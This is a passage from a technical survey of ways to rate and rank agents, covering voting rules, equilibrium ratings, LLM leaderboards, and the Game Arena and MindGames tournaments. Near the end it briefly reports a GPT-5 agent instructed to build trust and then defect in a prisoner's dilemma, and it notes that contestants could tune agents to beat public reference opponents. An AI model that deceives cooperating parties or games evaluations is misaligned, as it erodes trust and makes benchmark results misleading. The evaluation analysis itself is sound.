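so that no agent is preferred on average to a random draw from the lottery. This is an equilibrium strategy of a two-player zero-sum game. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a linear program can find it, and that it puts all the probability on the Condorcet winner when one exists. To rank all the agents, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents that the lottery uses, find a new lottery for the rest and continue until nobody is left.

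In the demand game, the voters can be three opponents that demand 3, 5 and 7, each ranking the agents by what they earn against it. The opponent that demands 3 ranks the agents 7, 5, 3. The one that demands 5 ranks them 5, 3, 7, and the one that demands 7 puts 3 first with the others tied. Demanding 5 beats demanding 3 by two votes to one and ties with demanding 7, while demanding 3 beats demanding 7. A lottery that always picks 5 is maximal, but because 5 and 7 tie, a lottery that picks each of them half the time is also maximal.

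Maximal lotteries are clone-invariant for candidates, but adding copies of a voter can change the result. For example, if the pool has three opponents that demand 3 rather than just one such opponent, demanding 7 beats both alternatives and becomes the Condorcet winner. This matters when agents in a pool rate each other, because copying an agent adds a voter as well as a candidate.

Voting also discards the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose agent A earns 5.1 from each of two opponents and 0 from a third, with whom it fails to reach a deal, while agent B earns 5 from all three. A wins by two votes to one, although it averages 3.4 and B averages 5. In a negotiation, an evaluator often most needs to know the difference between a slightly worse deal and no deal. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that scores may contain useful information that rankings leave out.

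### Elections among Atari agents and Diplomacy players

Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on eight agents and 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the agents, but the rules produced nearly identical overall rankings. Only A3C moved relative to the others, finishing between second and fifth depending on the rule. It did best under rules that emphasise first places, because it won many games outright.

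Nash averaging gave a four-way tie for first and based its ratings on four of the 54 games. Adding a human and a random agent produced a different four-way tie, again based on four games, only one of which it had used before. The voting rules kept the original eight agents in almost the same order after the additions. They ignore fewer tasks than Nash averaging because the evaluator, rather than an adversary, decides how much each task counts.

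The most relevant test for games with mixed interests used Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. The data came from 31,049 online games among 52,958 people. A full payoff table for these players would need about $10^{33}$ entries, which rules out the equilibrium methods. The remaining methods ranked the players using 28,049 games, and each ranking was tested on how well it predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. This was repeated for 50 random splits.

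Copeland's rule, which gives a player one point for each rival they beat head to head and half a point for each tie, was the most accurate. Both it and approval voting, which gives a point to each of the top two or three players in a game, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while the Borda count did significantly worse. So some voting rules can predict results in a complex general-sum game, but the test measured only finishing order, which suits methods that ignore payoff sizes.

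### Equilibrium without payoffs

*Nash without Numbers* uses voting to define equilibrium itself. For each choice the opponents could make, a player ranks its own options. If the opponents randomise, each ranking becomes a vote, weighted by the probability of the opponents' choice it corresponds to, and the player's best response is whatever wins the election. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response in this sense.

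This can change which strategies count as an equilibrium. In one Nash equilibrium of the demand game, both players demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7, and either demand earns 3 on average. Under majority voting, the opponent's demand of 7 accounts for 57 percent of the votes, and those votes rank demanding 3 first. Demanding 3 is therefore the only best response, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

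The researchers also worked out how much a player could lose by ignoring payoff sizes. Their result applies to two-player games in which a player's payoffs are never negative and add up to 1 for each choice by the opponent. In these games, with a suitable voting rule, a simple learning process that uses only rankings will approach strategies from which no player can gain more than 3/4 by switching. This guarantee is weak, since nobody can earn more than 1 in such a game.

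An application to real elections shows where the method is useful. Groups of four people each elected a leader, whose quiz score determined the group's payment. Participants rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the other three. The two most willing went into a run-off. The researchers knew who each participant wanted to win, but not how strongly. In about 30 percent of 115 elections, nobody could have got a result they preferred by voting differently or stating a different willingness to lead.

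### How quickly the methods find a ranking

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares several of these methods when data is limited. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method receives two agents' scores on one task and updates its ranking of the agents. Lanctot measured the share of agent pairs that each method put in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, so methods that found a good ranking early did better. One test used artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks, where each task's ranking was a noisy version of a known true ranking. Another used Atari data with eight agents and 57 games.

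| Method | Error on artificial data | Error on Atari data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Copeland | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Nash averaging | 0.088 | 0.106 |

These results are for artificial tasks that mostly agreed with the true ranking. Nash averaging did badly on both data sets, probably because its adversary concentrates on unusual tasks. Its Atari figure comes from a version that updates its strategies after each sample. Averaging the scores worked best on the artificial data and worst on the Atari data, even though Lanctot rescaled every game to the same range.

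The Atari comparison favours voting methods. Nobody knows the true ranking of those agents, so the study used the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings from individual games, which is itself the result of a voting rule. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smoothed version of the same disagreement, so its first place is not surprising. If an evaluator cares about the size of the scores, a different target ranking might be right. The artificial data avoids this problem, and the simplest method won there.

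### Choosing among properties

The table compares these methods with the ones described earlier. The last column shows what determines how much each opponent or task counts.

| Method | Works in general-sum games | Copies of an agent change nothing | Uses payoff sizes | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform score | Yes | No | Yes | The pool |
| Elo | Only if each match has a winner | No | No | The matches played |
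| Nash averaging | No | Yes | Yes | An equilibrium |
| NE-regret, highest-entropy equilibrium | Yes, if the equilibrium can be computed | No | Yes | An equilibrium |
| α-Rank, strong selection | Yes | No | No | A model of imitation |
| Payoff ratings, highest entropy | Yes | No | Yes | An equilibrium |
| Deviation ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | An equilibrium |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes, using rankings | Yes, unless they also vote | No | The evaluator |

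Deviation ratings have the first three properties, but they aren't the best choice for every evaluation. Clone invariance is useful if copies are in the pool by accident. But if 70 percent of the cars on a road run the same driving software, a new car will mostly meet that software, so the rating should count the copies. Lanctot and colleagues deliberately let duplicate tasks count for more, because an evaluator may consider some tasks more important than others.

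Some properties also conflict. A rule is population-consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, combining the groups doesn't change the result. An evaluator might want this so that an agent that wins on two halves of a benchmark also wins on the whole. But no deterministic rule can both be population-consistent and always choose the Condorcet winner. In the pentathlon, an evaluator who insists on Condorcet winners must choose C. One who prefers population consistency could use the Borda count, which ties A and C.

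Maximal lotteries have both properties because they allow randomness. However, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) warns that regularisation, which adds a smoothing term to the calculation, doesn't generally preserve these guarantees. A lottery may also be unsatisfactory for someone who has to choose one agent. If three agents beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third, and that person still has to decide which to use.

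## Tournaments between language models

Companies increasingly use language models for tasks that involve other agents, such as negotiating a price or working in a team. How well a model does on these tasks depends on which other models it meets, so researchers have begun to compare models by having them play games against each other. As with agents trained by reinforcement learning, changing the opponents can change the ranking.

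A tournament supports narrower conclusions than a study of training algorithms. Li and Wellman trained each algorithm with ten seeds, so they could estimate how much results vary between training runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5.2, so tournament organisers can resample the games but not the training runs. This hardly matters to a company choosing which model to buy, since it will use the same model that played. But a win doesn't show that the developer's training method is better, or that the method would produce an equally strong model again.

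### A leaderboard as a three-player game

Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, ranks language models by users' votes rather than by games. A user submits a prompt, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings with Elo, which assumes a single scale of strength explains all the results. The ratings are averages over whatever prompts users submit, so many similar prompts can raise or lower a model's rating.

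Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat such a leaderboard as a game with three players. Two of them, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model, and the third chooses a prompt. Let $u$ be a judge's preference for the king's answer over the rebel's, from −1 to 1. The payoffs are

$$u_{\text{king}} = u, \qquad u_{\text{prompt}} = |u|, \qquad u_{\text{rebel}} = -u,$$

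except that the rebel gets −1 for choosing the same model as the king. Without this penalty, both might choose the strongest model. Every prompt would then produce a tie, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt to another.

The game is general-sum and can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It starts with players who make frequent mistakes and gradually makes them more careful. Player $i$ chooses strategy $a$ with probability proportional to

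$$t_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\tau},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ and $t_i$ is a starting distribution. When $\tau$ is very large, payoffs hardly matter and play follows $t_i$. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, which is unique in almost all games.

The usual starting distribution gives every strategy the same probability, and this makes the result depend on copies. With two different prompts, each starts at 1/2. If someone adds two copies of the second prompt, that prompt and its copies start with 3/4 between them, and the process may end at a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the starting distribution with a new measure, affinity entropy, that counts strategies as similar if they lead to similar payoffs. In the simplest case, some strategies are exact copies and all others are completely different. If $m_g$ is the total probability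 of a group $g$ of copies, the version they use is

$$H = 1 - \sum_g m_g^2.$$

This measure is highest when every group has the same total probability, so the second prompt and its copies together have probability 1/2. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium. The same measure can also be used to select a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* offers an alternative approach that doesn't use entropy.

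Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models, the newest from 2024, and 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. At first, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 of these, Gemini dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead of affinity entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed too.

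Ratings that aren't affected by copies can still reflect a judge's bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and came first, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have preferred its own answers. The ratings also depend heavily on the small share of prompts that best separate the strongest models.

A simulation suggests how a leaderboard might affect model development. Each simulated model had a level of ability in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. At every step, the researchers added a new model that would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill most common in the prompts, because improving it raised the average fastest. Under equilibrium ratings, they improved across a wider range of skills. This shows developers' incentives under the strong assumption that they care only about the leaderboard.

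### Rating each role in Werewolf

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. It began with chess. According to Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the public is shown knockout matches, but the ranking is based on matches in which every model plays every other. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that poker and Werewolf were being added, and presented Werewolf as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that AI assistants need.

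*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for leading models as of February 2026, with eleven models in chess, ten in poker and eight in Werewolf. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results are more useful for comparing evaluation methods than for choosing a model today.

In this version of Werewolf, eight players secretly receive roles: two werewolves, a seer who can learn one player's role each night, a doctor who can protect a player, and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves eliminate a player at night, and during the day all players discuss and vote on whom to expel. The werewolves win if they match the villagers in number, and the villagers win if they expel both werewolves.

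A model's win rate depends partly on which roles it gets. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats under standard rules, the villagers' side won 73 percent of 500 games. The organisers changed the rules to make the game more even, for instance by stopping the doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row. These changes lowered the villagers' win rate to 57 percent.

The ratings come from a three-player game like the LiveBench one in *Deviation Ratings*, with roles in place of tasks. Two players each choose a model, and the third is rewarded for choosing a role that separates them. If $v(a, r)$ is the win rate of model $a$ in role $r$, a player who chooses $a$ against $b$ gets

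$$u_A(r,a,b) = v(a,r) - v(b,r).$$

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues select the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. It gives a probability $\sigma(r,b)$ to each combination of a role and an opposing model, and a model's rating is its average result against these combinations:

$$\text{rating}(a) = \sum_r \Big[\sum_b \sigma(r,b)\, u_A(r,a,b)\Big].$$

Each bracket is one role's contribution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost points as the seer, who has to share what they know without making the others suspicious. GPT-5 mini lost points in every role. A role's contribution also depends on how often the equilibrium uses that role, so it isn't a measure of skill alone.

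A small difference between estimated win rates may be luck, so before solving the game, the researchers replace each pair of rates with the probability that one model's true rate is higher, treating each rate as normally distributed. This should give less weight to noisy comparisons. But the formula they give for the spread, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, is the standard deviation of a single game, which doesn't fall as more games are played. The adjustment as written therefore treats well-measured and poorly measured differences alike. With win rates of 60 and 50 percent, it gives a probability of 0.56 however large the sample is. If the models shared the seats evenly, each played about 3,900 games as the seer, and a formula that used this number would give a probability of almost 1. A separate bootstrap, which resamples the 31,472 games 1,000 times, does take the sample size into account.

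The researchers compared these ratings with Elo and with OpenSkill, an open-source system that estimates both a player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. All three gave broadly the same ranking. The researchers report that the equilibrium ratings had narrower confidence intervals and separated the top models better. However, a second version of Elo, based on how often each model did better than each other model, did about as well. The 95 percent intervals from this version and from the equilibrium ratings each separate three of the seven pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

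The methods agreed partly because there were no cycles. For each pair of models, the researchers counted which one won more often when their results differed, and these comparisons put all eight models in a single order. Copeland's rule therefore gave the same ranking. Samples of only 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average, so an apparent cycle in a small tournament may be noise.

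### Chips won and opponents beaten

Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player poker. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the models swapping seats. Models could see the earlier hands in each block of 100, including the opponent's cards, so they could adapt. The organisers instructed them to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise reasonably try to protect its chips or play an entertaining game. The results therefore describe how each model plays under these instructions.

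The table shows the eight models that played all three games. The poker score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The Werewolf rating is in percentage points.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker | Werewolf (equilibrium) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 5.5 | −0.36 | 124 |
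| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | −1.12 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | −1.31 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | −3.67 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | −5.28 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in chess and Werewolf but came eighth of ten in poker. It played poker too cautiously, folding 44 percent of the time when it had the big blind and the opponent opened with a raise. Its lead in chess is uncertain, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored slightly higher when games started from a variety of openings.

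Grok 4 came third in poker by chips won, behind GPT-5.2 and o3, but it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Its score came from large wins over weak players, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 percent of their matches. A model could lose 5 big blinds per 100 hands to each of eight opponents, win 300 from the ninth, and still average about 29, slightly more than Grok 4 did.

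The better number depends on the purpose. The models were trying to win chips, and by that measure Grok 4 did well. But its score depends on having weak opponents to exploit. Poker is zero-sum, so GPT-5 mini's losses raised the average score of the other nine models by 10.5. If GPT-5 mini left the tournament, that average would fall to zero, and the scores of models that had relied on beating it would fall the most. The ranking among Concordia agents had changed in a similar way when the leader among the organisers' bots came last among the finalists.

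The number of opponents a model beat does not show how many chips it won or lost, or how it did against a particular opponent. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Neither figure measures exploitability, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat each model.

### TrueSkill, win rate and reward in MindGames

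*MindGames* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The contest's four games were a three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, the zero-sum game Colonel Blotto, the team word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf. One division was limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

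Some teams had trained their agents with reinforcement learning, but the contest still tested particular agents. In2AI won both divisions of the three-game track with a trained 8-billion-parameter model. It also entered versions from different stages of training and with different settings, but these don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The contest used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games. It describes each agent's skill by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, starting at 25 and 8.33. After each game, the means move according to how surprising the result was, and they move more for agents whose skill is still uncertain. Ignoring draws, the predicted probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ is

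$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ sets how much luck affects a game. With the usual $\beta$ of 4.17, a lead of 5 points means a 65 percent chance of winning between two new agents, but about 80 percent once both have a $\sigma$ of 1. Unlike standard Elo, TrueSkill can handle games with teams or more than two players.

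These were the results for the prisoner's dilemma in the division for small models:

| Team | Games | Win rate | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 195 | 97.9% | 39.3 |
| Corleone | 139 | 47.5% | 29.0 |
| STARS | 163 | 17.8% | 25.1 |
| RLGaming | 257 | 1.9% | 19.3 |
| Odyssean | 152 | 7.2% | 18.9 |

TrueSkill and win rate put the agents in the same order except in the last two places, where the TrueSkill ratings are too close to separate them. The two rankings differ more in the division without a size limit. One of Odyssean's agents won 86 percent of its games there and one of RLGaming's won 69 percent, but their TrueSkill ratings were 34.8 and 34.9. Beating a strong opponent raises an agent's TrueSkill rating more than beating a weak one, while win rate counts both wins equally.

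Cumulative reward adds 1 for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss, so it also depends on how many games an agent plays. An agent that wins 60 percent of its games and loses the rest has a total of 10 after 50 games and 50 after 250. In the three-game track, rewards ranged from about −120 to 170 and TrueSkill from about 0 to 50, and the organisers concluded that TrueSkill can hide large differences in performance. But the two scales have different units, and a TrueSkill gap of 5 points is substantial. Differences in how the two measures rank the agents are better evidence that the measures disagree than differences in the spread of the scores.

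In Secret Mafia, small models had higher TrueSkill ratings but the other models had higher rewards, so the two metrics seemed to rank the divisions differently. The ratings aren't directly comparable, however, because the divisions had separate pools of opponents.

Invalid moves were a more serious problem and affected all three metrics. Half of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage included at least one. The top-rated small agent made invalid moves in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent did so in 129 of them, and an opponent forfeited in 61. *MindGames* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes. If an opponent forfeits in 40 percent of an agent's games and the agent wins half of the rest, its win rate is 70 percent, even though it is only average at the game.

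*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* deals with this by separately estimating how likely a game is to end early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and who wins if it doesn't. It uses about 38,000 two-player matches from TextArena, the platform on which MindGames runs. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors in MindGames. Its simple choice between two actions probably helped, but the software also replaced every invalid decision with "cooperate". An agent that tried to defect in the wrong format would therefore have looked cooperative.

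### A frozen pool of opponents

The organisers released a fixed set of opponents from the division for small models so that later agents could be compared with the 2025 entrants. The set has three opponents for the prisoner's dilemma, Colonel Blotto and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule, and only its own rating changes. The schedule prevents agents from raising their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines that are always online, as happened during the contest's open stage.

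In the prisoner's dilemma, a new agent plays 12 games with each pair of the three reference agents, for a total of 36. In2AI's agent is in two of the three pairs, so the result depends largely on how the new agent does against it. With 36 games, a win rate near one half has a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so only large differences are detectable. Since anyone can download the reference agents, a team could also tune its agent to beat them, as it could with Melting Pot's bots.

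### When winning doesn't help anyone else

In Werewolf, a good player also benefits its teammates, since the whole team wins or loses together. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured this by replacing one member of a team with another model and comparing the team's win rates. Adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the team's win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. The researchers also tried to rank pairs of models as partners, but almost half of the comparisons between pairs had no data.

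Werewolf is a limited test of cooperation because any two players want either the same result or opposite results. No player has to divide a gain with a partner whose interests only partly match their own. Game Arena's organisers list mixed-motive cooperation among the abilities that future games should test.

The prisoner's dilemma in MindGames is closer to this situation, but its scoring removes most of the shared interest. Over five rounds, each player chooses separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Each pair gets the usual points: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. At the end, the player with the most points, or every player tied for the most, gets a reward of 1, and everyone else gets −1.

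| Behaviour | Points | Final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All three always cooperate | 30, 30, 30 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One defects against both others in the last round | 34, 27, 27 | 1, −1, −1 |
| All three always defect | 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |

Agents earn three times as many points when everyone cooperates as when everyone defects, but their rewards are the same in both cases. Win rate and cumulative reward therefore can't show whether agents learned to cooperate. TrueSkill may encourage defection, since a tie between equally rated agents leaves their ratings about the same, while defecting in the last round would produce a clear winner.

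RLGaming's GPT-5 agent had instructions to use deceptive strategies in this game, such as building trust by cooperating early and then defecting. These strategies suit a contest in which only the highest score counts. An evaluator would have to report every player's points to show whether an agent succeeded at the others' expense.
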